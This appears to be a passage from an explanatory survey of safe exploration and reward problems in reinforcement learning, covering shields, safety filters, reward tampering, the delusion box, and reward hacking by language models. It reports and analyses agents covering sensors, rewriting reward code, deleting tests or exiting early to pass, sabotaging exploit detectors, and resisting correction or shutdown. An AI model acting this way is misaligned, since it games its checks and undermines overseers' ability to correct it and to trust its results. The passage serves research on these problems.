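Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit makes no sense when every violation is a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero and trained eleven methods on difficult tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one of these, a robot has to drive to a series of goals among hazards. Seven of the methods did as follows:

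| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 88% | −2.5 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |

Among these seven, the safer a method was, the less reward it earned. The safest ones mostly failed to do the task at all, and even they had a violation in about one episode in eight.

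Wagner and colleagues blame CPO's poor reward on its recovery step. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a prize and a hazard. The quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the corridor, so the recovery step teaches the agent to stay out, although it could have learned to enter the room and avoid the hazard. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. Lagrangian methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so λ can never come down if it rises too high.

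SB-TRPO did much better on easier tasks, with no violations in 98% to 100% of episodes when the robot only had to obey a speed limit. But these figures describe trained policies, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training. They tested seven safe methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it earned the most reward of any safe method in only two. P3O earned the most in eight but met the limit in 71%.

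Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods throughout training on the easiest level, which revealed violations that a table of final results would not show. In a task where a humanoid robot had to walk below a speed limit, all four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. In two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably because, the researchers explain, the agent first has to discover what is unsafe.

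### Blocking actions before they happen

A *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the method in 2018. Designers write the rule, such as "the tank never overflows", in formal logic and provide a simplified description of how the environment can respond to each action. A program works out which states could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield replaces every action that might lead to one.

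Building the shield for the workshop requires knowing only that fast use can break the machine, while planning also requires knowing the probability p that it will. Without p, the shield can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from an even chance, so it always blocks fast use, even at p = 0.10, where fast use is the better policy.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies *safety filters*, which do the same job in environments with continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action might take the agent out of the set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter never fails, even during training. It also proves that any learning method that converges in ordinary MDPs still converges with the filter in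 place, because the filter and the environment together form another MDP. If the agent learns the best policy in that MDP, the agent and filter together do as well as the best policy that never risks failure.

Oh and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety need not reduce performance. This is true compared with the best policy that never takes a risk, but the filter can still reduce performance below that of the best policy overall, as it does in the workshop.

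The agent itself may not learn to be safe. If it proposes fast use and the filter substitutes careful use, the agent gets the same reward as if it had proposed careful use. It therefore has no reason to prefer either, and might break the machine as soon as somebody removes the filter. According to Oh and colleagues, the filter must stay in place after training.

Finding the safe set is the hard part. According to Oh and colleagues, exact computation is impractical with more than six continuous dimensions, and the tasks they chose from Safety Gymnasium have over 40. They therefore used reinforcement learning to estimate which states were safe for a simulated car and to train a fallback policy for keeping it safe. They built two filters from these. The first used only the estimates, and it reduced violations without eliminating them. The second simulated the car taking the proposed action and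 then following the fallback policy, and it allowed the action only if the car would come to a safe stop.

With the second filter, the agent had no violations in two tasks, over five training runs of each, and earned at least as much reward as agents trained without a filter. This is much better than the results with any of the cost limits, but the filter had far more information because it could simulate the result of every action before the car took it. The method also needs a known safe state, such as standing still for a car, and an aircraft in flight doesn't have one. The violation count covers only the agent that was learning the task, so it excludes any crashes in the simulator while the fallback policy was learning to prevent them.

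### Expanding from a known safe area

If nobody can work out the safe set in advance, the agent may be able to discover it gradually. Suppose a machine has a speed dial and must not exceed 100 degrees. At speed 10 it runs at 60 degrees, and its designers know that each extra unit of speed adds at most 5 degrees, so any speed up to 18 is safe. If the agent tries 18 and measures 84 degrees, speeds up to 21.2 are safe too, and it can continue from there.

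SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies this approach to noisy measurements. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at untested points, with a margin of error that narrows near tested points. SafeOpt tests a setting only if the pessimistic end of this margin is safe. Among the safe settings, it chooses ones that might perform best or might show that further settings are safe. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues later used a version of SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-rotor drone.

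SafeOpt chooses settings one at a time and has no states, so it can always go back to an earlier setting. An agent in an MDP also needs a way back, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did. Matteo Turchetta and colleagues added this requirement to SafeOpt's approach in 2016 and tested the method on a map of Martian terrain. Their agent was given a model of where each move would lead but had to learn which places were safe.

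*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the agent doesn't know where its moves lead. The agent starts in a safe area that it already knows how to move around in, and it knows a limit on how much the result of an action can change when the state or action changes slightly. From each past move, it can therefore calculate a region that must contain the result of a similar move. If it has made several similar moves, the result must lie where their regions overlap. The agent tries a new action only if every point in the overlap is safe, meaning that it knows how to get back to the starting area from there.

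The guarantee is absolute, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. But the absolute guarantee applies only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it doesn't apply in the workshop, where the result of fast use is random.

All these methods depend on a correct assumption about how quickly things can change. If the machine's temperature rises by 8 degrees per unit above speed 15, it could reach 109 degrees by speed 18, and the agent would overheat the machine while following the method exactly. The methods also cannot reach a safe area if a dangerous one separates it from where the agent starts. Oh and colleagues add that Gaussian processes become hard to use in large problems.

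### A person who blocks catastrophes

A person can often recognise a disaster without being able to write a rule for it. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had a human overseer watch an agent learning to play Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes included moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions took over the blocking.

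When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, as in Pong, this method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent that was only penalised for catastrophes kept causing them, because its neural network lost earlier learning as it was trained further. In Road Runner, which was harder, the classifier reduced catastrophes, but the agent found situations where the classifier failed to block it. An agent seeking reward tends to find such gaps, because an action that the classifier wrongly allows may bring a high reward.

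The main drawback is the human time required, which grows as catastrophes become rarer. If the classifier needs 1,000 examples and the agent attempts a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps, somebody has to watch ten million steps, which takes 278 hours at a tenth of a second each. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of labour in more complex environments. The method also assumes that the overseer can see the danger in time, which is reasonable in Pong but not for an action whose harm appears weeks later.

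### Training in a simulator

Developers usually handle dangerous exploration by letting it happen in a simulator, where a reset undoes any accident. Training there is also much faster. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm for 500 million steps in 13 minutes, while a physical arm making the same movements in real time would take about 116 days.

But somebody has to write the simulator, and that takes much of the knowledge that reinforcement learning was supposed to do without. The agent learns by trial and error in the simulator, so it can be wrong wherever the simulator is wrong. If machines break less often in the workshop's simulator than in reality, the agent may learn to run them fast and then ruin a real one.

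A common remedy is to vary the simulator during training so that the agent learns a policy that works under many conditions. This may not be enough, because the range of simulated conditions acts as a prior. A poor prior can still lead the agent to break the machine, just as it can when an agent plans over its beliefs.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected that some things, such as human-AI interactions, would be too hard to simulate, and that developers would start training agents directly in the real world. Language-model agents now learn partly on real software, although AI companies try to isolate the computers used for this training.

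### Penalties for closing off options

Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers have looked for a general penalty. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one based on which states the agent can still reach. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which is where things would be if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = β × the average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

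R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. Breaking the workshop's machine makes one of its two states unreachable, so the penalty is β/2, even if nobody has told the agent that broken machines are bad. If the penalty applies once, any β above 2 makes careful use the better policy at p = 0.10.

A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing from the previous step onwards. The penalty also counts all states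 equally, so losing access to a trivial state matters as much as losing access to an important one.

The formula requires the agent to know which states it can reach. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues showed how to estimate this from experience. They trained a network to predict which of two observations came first. If two events always happen in the same order, the step between them is probably irreversible. Their agent could then avoid such steps, and in some simple tasks it learned to cause no side effects. But the network needs examples of irreversible events. An agent that has never seen a machine break has no data showing that Broken always comes after Working.

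The people who write a software tool often know whether its effects can be undone. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office where every tool has a label for its effect. Moving a calendar event counts as a change that the agent can correct later. Sending an email counts as destructive, because it can't be taken back once someone has read it. With these labels, a program can check from the record of an agent's actions whether the agent asked the user before every destructive one.

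In the main test, an untrained 4-billion-parameter language model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times. Training on correct examples improved its behaviour, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to an online shop with tools it hadn't seen. During this training the model saw the tools' names and descriptions but not the labels, and it learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before any irreversible action. Adding the labels to the descriptions helped only a little.

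### Learning from one-bit warnings

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues collected several of these problems in AI Safety Gridworlds, the set of tasks that includes the off switch and the whisky described earlier. Each task has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers wanted. In the safe exploration task, an agent on an island must reach a goal without stepping into the water.

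*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests language models on five of the other tasks. The model plans a series of moves, then sees its reward and a warning for each dangerous step. The warning doesn't explain what was wrong. After three attempts, the model writes a short list of rules that it follows in the next round. Its weights never change, so it carries only the rules forward.

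In one task, the direct route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. This route has a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a small detour scores 43 on both. After one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe. By the third round, its median number of warnings was zero in all five tasks. But in a task where a supervisor is present only half the time, its median hidden score was still 25, compared with 41 for the safe route.

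People can easily read and correct the rules, unlike the weights of a neural network. The rules also worked fairly well despite false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, hidden scores fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the supervisor task. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse.

He also claims that models that reflect only on their reward become less safe, but the evidence is weak. It comes mainly from a boat race where the median hidden score was −10 with reflection on reward alone and 20 with no reflection. The visible reward was lower too, at −5 instead of 10, so the model was not giving up safety for reward. The model was also told in its prompts after every attempt that there had been no safety warnings, even when it had done something dangerous. In the box task, the model did take the higher visible reward and the lower hidden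 score, but so did a model that reasoned step by step without reflecting on earlier attempts.

The model receives warnings only after the dangerous step, so it has to push the box into the corner before it can learn not to. This is acceptable in a gridworld, which resets after each attempt. The model needs far fewer mistakes to learn than the methods with cost limits do, probably because it has already learned a lot about boxes and corners from its training text.

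The guarantees below all depend on the information in the middle column being correct.

| Method | Prior knowledge required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP | A cost signal and a limit | In expectation, once solved |
| Shield or perfect safety filter | Every possible result of each action, and which states are failures | Always |
| SafeOpt and its successors | A safe starting point and how smoothly safety varies | With high probability |
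| Bıyık and colleagues' method | A safe starting area, a limit on how fast results change, and no randomness | Always |
| Human blocking with a classifier | A person who recognises every catastrophe in time | None |
| Simulator training | A simulator that matches reality | None in the real world |
| Side-effect penalty | A baseline and a measure of which states are reachable | None |
| One-bit warnings | Something that detects dangerous steps | None |

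## Reward as an observed signal

A reward, like a detector's warning of a dangerous step, helps only if it is right. A planner can apply its reward function to any outcome it predicts, but a learner only receives a number after each step and has to infer what produces it. This number, the *reward signal*, may differ from the value the reward function assigns to the outcome because a sensor fails, a program has a bug or a supervisor makes a mistake.

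Standard definitions tend not to distinguish the reward signal from what it is meant to measure. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) quotes the field's "reward hypothesis", which equates all goals with maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal (called reward)". By that definition, an agent that raises the signal by interfering with its sensor is succeeding.

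### Covering the sensor

An agent that predicts the signal chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + …,

where r̂ₜ is the number it will receive at step t. An agent that applies its present reward function R to predicted outcomes maximises the expected value of

R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + ….

The two are equivalent as long as the sensor works. Suppose a camera monitors the workshop's machine and sends the agent 1 for careful use, 2 for fast use and 0 when the machine is idle or broken. In one step, the agent can tape a photograph of a fast-running machine over the lens, and the camera then sends 2 forever. At p = 0.12, the best policy without the tape is careful use, worth 10.

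| Choice | Value by predicted signal | Value by present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Careful use, lens uncovered | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the lens, then careful use | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The agent that chooses actions by their predicted signal covers the lens, and the other does not, although both predict the same events, including that the tape does nothing for the workshop. A planner with a perfect model of the machine and the camera would also cover the lens if its objective were the signal, so the danger comes from the objective rather than from an inaccurate model. But a learner has only the signal as evidence of what is being rewarded. Until somebody covers the lens, its past rewards are equally consistent with a reward for running the machine and a reward for the lens showing a running machine.

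Designers could avoid the problem by giving the agent the reward function. For the workshop, this takes a line or two of code, but for most goals, nobody knows how to write the function. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that there is no clear way to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that selects actions accordingly. Language models can now act on such instructions, but they learned to do so partly from reward signals.

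### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. The agents in the paper are idealised planners like AIXI. One maximises reward, and because its reward is part of what it observes, it can use the box to set that reward to the maximum of 1.

The agent may be unsure whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would otherwise earn the maximum. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

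P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For an agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly, this is two thirds. For one that earns 0.9, it is 91%.

A fixed goal doesn't prevent this if the goal refers to observations. Ring and Orseau's second agent gets a value of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will use the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1 in 128. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment doesn't use the box constantly, because using the box gives it no information about the world outside.

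The reward-maximising agent has little left to do once its reward is always 1. If something could still change the agent's code and so end the reward, the agent's best policy is, under some conditions, the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses the delusion box by calculating the value of an outcome from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Tape over the lens changes what the agent sees, but an agent that remembers putting it there still knows what the machine is doing. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. But designers would notice that mistake immediately, while a slight error in the agent's model of what a sensor measures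 could go unnoticed for a long time.

The agent also needs a function to apply to its model. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that it learn one. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the proposal, the agent assigns probabilities to many candidate functions U and updates them from its history of actions and observations, h. It then chooses the action a with the largest

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

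where the first sum runs over possible future histories and the second over candidate functions. The reward signal is now evidence about what is valuable, so a false signal has no value in itself. But it can still mislead the agent.

### When any signal could be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examine how badly. They add a corruption function C to the MDP, so that in state s the agent observes

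r̂ = C(s, ṙ),

where ṙ is the true reward. For instance, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always sends 1. The same notation covers a badly chosen reward, a hijacked reward channel and a misunderstood supervisor.

Their first result is that if the corruption can take any form, the agent can't learn the true rewards at all. Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 has a twin in which every true reward ṙ becomes 1 − ṙ, with a corruption function that makes the agent see exactly the same signals. The agent must behave the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

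This resembles Heaven or Hell, except that an agent in Hell finds out where it is. The robot can spend years in the shower without learning whether its reward there is true. If it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward could be the false one. A planner that already has the true reward function doesn't have this problem.

An agent can still do badly under milder assumptions. Everitt and colleagues describe environments without traps, where the agent can stay in any state, many states have high true rewards and at most two have false signals. An agent that maximises the signal there can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states whose signals could be false. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9. An agent that uses the signal only as evidence, as Dewey proposed, can lose just as much. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior,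 but the same signals could come from another environment where that state is the worst and one that looked bad is the best.

The agent can't find this out because each state reports only on itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. If at most q states give false reports, reports from more than 2q states are enough to determine a state's true reward, because the majority must be right. One report from a state known to be safe is also enough. With this kind of feedback, the average regret of the agent that seeks true reward goes to zero.

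In the workshop, adding two more cameras would let the majority of readings overrule the camera with tape over its lens, unless the agent could cover the new ones as well. If there is no limit on how many reports are false, the first result applies again. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories, careful human evaluations and a supervisor's behaviour can all give an agent information about states it isn't in.

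In *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random among good options instead of always taking the best. If 1,000 states have a high signal and ten of those signals are false, a random pick has a 1% chance of landing on a false one, while an agent that looks for the highest signal may go straight to a false one.

### Changing the function or its inputs

*Reward tampering* means raising the reward signal by changing the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into two kinds. An agent can rewrite the program that calculates the reward, or it can falsify the information the program receives, as the tape does. They use causal diagrams to work out when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning something that helps the agent achieve its objective. If tampering can't affect the quantity the agent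 is maximising, the agent has no reason to do it.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend that an agent judge predicted futures by its current reward function. Suppose the agent could reprogram the workshop's computer to send a reward of 1,000 at every step. Its current function would still value those steps only by what the machine earns, so the agent would gain nothing from the change. This deals with changes to the program, but to deal with false inputs, the agent must also apply the function to the machine's predicted state instead of the camera's picture of it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that their design principles, combined, can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

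Judging the future by its current reward function can also make an agent resist correction. At p = 0.10, fast use of the machine is worth 10.53 under that function and careful use is worth 10. If the designers want to add a penalty for broken machines, the agent can predict that the penalty would make it use the machine carefully. That is a loss of 0.53 under its current function, so it has reason to stop them. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its current function has no such reason, but it will mispredict its own behaviour if the function is changed.

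### The case that advanced agents would interfere

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would tamper with its reward even if its designers always sent the right one. Its example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience perfectly. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera sees.

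The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a card that says 1 in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the reward follows the camera, the agent can leave the card there and gain an extra 0.4 on every later step, for a discounted total of 39.6. Even if the agent loses a whole step's reward by testing, the test is worthwhile when the agent thinks the probability that reward follows the camera is above about 1.5%.

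When the agent runs the test, it receives a reward of 1 while the box still shows 0.6, so it can rule out the box's display as the source of its reward. The designers meant the number as a message about the world, but no observation can refute the idea that they just wanted the number to be sent.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It may never consider where its reward comes from |
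| It plans rationally and understands when an experiment is worth the cost | It may act on habits that training reinforced |
| It has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | Designers may find a way to build in such a bias |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Supervisors may detect the test and punish it |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably secure its reward, unless theory rules it out | Designers may restrict its actions |
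| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest, if winning is possible | People may keep a decisive advantage |

The last two assumptions take the argument from interference to catastrophe. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent would keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1. Because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, they conclude that it would leave none for humanity to survive on.

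The argument for interference is more convincing than the argument for using up all the energy on Earth. An agent that has already made its reward 99.99% secure gains very little from more protection, and it will compete with people for that gain only if it cares about the distant future and has nothing better to do. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or making the agent care only about the near future, as a remedy. At a discount factor of 0, the workshop's agent wouldn't spend a step taping the lens, but it would also always choose fast use, however likely that was to break the machine.

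The other remedies they discuss are imitating people, quantilisation, risk aversion and inferring the reward from human behaviour. They have concerns about all four.

### Whether trained agents want reward

These arguments all concern an agent that chooses actions by predicting reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such an agent. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. His argument covers policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

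REINFORCE uses the reward only in its training updates, so the policy doesn't have to predict reward or even represent it. If the agent has never covered the lens, no update has made covering it more likely. If an untrained policy would cover the lens once in a million steps, there is a 90% chance that it never does so in 100,000 steps of training, and covering the lens becomes less likely as training makes careful use more likely.

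In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button when a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put rubbish away. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

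One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about many other things. Turner also rejects the appeal to proofs that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy, because they assume the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

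He acknowledges most of the limits of his position. He agrees that AIXI maximises reward, and he expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in it. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he also accepts much of a comment that programs which search ahead, as AlphaGo does, partly maximise reward directly. His essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an agent might seize the button to stop anybody from changing its goals, which means an agent may interfere with its reward even if it doesn't want reward.

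The disagreement is therefore mainly about what kind of agent training produces. An agent that does well at many unfamiliar video games has to work out from its rewards what counts as success in each. If it pursues whatever the rewards indicate, Cohen and colleagues' argument may apply to it regardless of its deeper motives. But it might instead use the score only as a clue to how to win, and have no interest in editing it. *General agents need world models* (2025) cites growing evidence that agents trained without a model may learn one anyway, and even learn to plan. This makes it more plausible that a trained agent could predict its reward, but not that it would choose its actions to get that reward.

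### Evidence that could settle the dispute

One test based on Turner's definition is to train an agent where completing the task and receiving reward always go together, then tell it truthfully that it can now have only one. The agent must never have earned reward by tampering during training, or it might only be repeating a habit. What it does with the signal also matters, because an agent protecting its goals could disconnect the signal, while one that wants reward would set it to the maximum.

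*Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests that supervisors could also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to detect when an agent is planning to manipulate them, and then adjust its reward. But if detection lowers the agent's reward, training may teach it to plan in ways that interpretability tools miss.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on tasks that allowed increasingly serious forms of cheating, from flattering users to altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it access to code that appeared to calculate its reward. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

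Mia Taylor and colleagues found a broader effect in 2025 when they trained models to copy about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks. Afterwards, the models preferred graders who knew less and, when they could write their own reward functions, tended to write ones that gave high rewards. The models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have the same effect.

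The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about loopholes in some programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks with reinforcement learning. The model learned to exploit the loopholes and also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect such exploits. When the team stated in the training prompts that using the loopholes was acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

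The last result supports Turner's claim that rewards alone don't determine an agent's goals, because similar rewards for similar behaviour had very different effects. The first two are less reassuring, because the models went from small-scale cheating to interfering with reward functions, which nobody had directly trained them to do. A language model is also trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it is more likely than a rubbish-collecting robot to consider them early on. Turner says he hadn't yet analysed this case. None of the three experiments meets the conditions of the test above, since the models had all learned to cheat first.

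### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Designers who can't write the reward function can try to learn it from people before or during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score R, usually on the assumption that people prefer A to B with probability

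1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

People are expected to prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher. The agent then trains on these scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to write a reward function for.

The reward model is reliable only for outputs like those people have compared, and training tends to push the agent towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. People can also compare only what they see. Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

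Developers can correct such mistakes by collecting new comparisons during training. But according to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the agent could then manipulate the person to change what it learns. Suppose an agent thinks its owner is equally likely to want a report or a summary. A report is worth 10 if the owner wants one, a summary is worth 4 if the owner wants that, and anything else is worth 0. Asking honestly has an expected value of 7. If the agent can pressure the owner into saying "report" and takes every answer at face value, it expects 10 from doing so and will apply the pressure. If it recognises that a forced answer is no evidence of what the owner wants, it expects only 5 from the same plan and will ask honestly.

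### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a reward function that somebody has written but doesn't take it literally. It assumes that the designer chose the function because it produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If R is the true function, the probability that the designer writes R̃ is proportional to

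exp(β × the value, according to R, of the behaviour that R̃ produces in those environments),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true function.

Suppose the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt, and it later comes to lava. Lava made no difference in the tests, so any value for it is consistent with the stated reward function. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of losing 100 points by crossing lava, the expected loss is 10 points. Crossing would save only four steps at one point each, so the robot won't do it.

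The robot has to recognise that lava is new and know which environments the designer had in mind. It may avoid harmless things for the same reason that it avoids lava. Finding the exact probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out the behaviour that every function the designer might have written would produce.

### Reasons to defer

In an assistance game, a person and an agent both act to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent learns about the function from the person's actions, so it can benefit from letting the person intervene.

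For example, an agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, but deferring has an expected value of 7, because the person blocks the harmful action. Even if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7.

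The agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and deferring to the same fallible person is worth about 8.9, so it will act without asking. This is right if its confidence is justified, but a badly mistaken agent can be just as confident. Ryan Carey gave examples in 2018 where errors in the agent's assumptions about the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

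The agent also has to interpret the person's behaviour correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads what its supervisor does in one state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overvalues that state. A person who always makes the best choice behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who always makes the worst one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out such alternatives. The agent has to be given some information about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want.

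## Strategies the designers did not intend

In most reinforcement learning, somebody writes a reward, such as a game score or a set of tests, and the agent learns to score well on it without trying to infer what people want. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward as implemented while failing to do what the designers wanted. An agent can do this by tampering with the process that produces the reward, or by finding behaviour that scores well for reasons the designers overlooked.

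### How an exploit becomes a habit

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build many of the programming tasks they use to train language models. They take a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, reset the project to its state before the fix, and ask the model to repair it. Hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it determine the model's reward. A model can pass without repairing anything if it deletes tests, writes code that recognises the test inputs, or ends the program early with a signal of success. Developers usually copy the project's whole history too, so the model may be able to find the real fix there.

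A policy gradient update reinforces a trick that passes the tests just as it reinforces a real repair. Suppose a model passes the tests by ending the program early once in 1,000 attempts. If it writes eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, it will use the trick about eight times. When the other seven answers to that problem fail, GRPO reinforces the trick and discourages the others. On problems too hard for the model to solve, the trick is the only behaviour training can reinforce.

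The habit may then grow quickly. If each update multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5, the model uses it in about 5% of attempts after ten updates, 50% after 17 and 94% after 24. Someone who reads a few dozen answers early in training could easily miss it.

Models may also hack when they could have succeeded honestly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models puzzles in which they could edit both their solution and the file that tested it. Some models that could do the mathematics stopped doing it during training and cheated instead. Models that otherwise didn't learn to cheat did so if the examples they had copied beforehand contained even a trace of cheating.

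### When a proxy is safe to optimise

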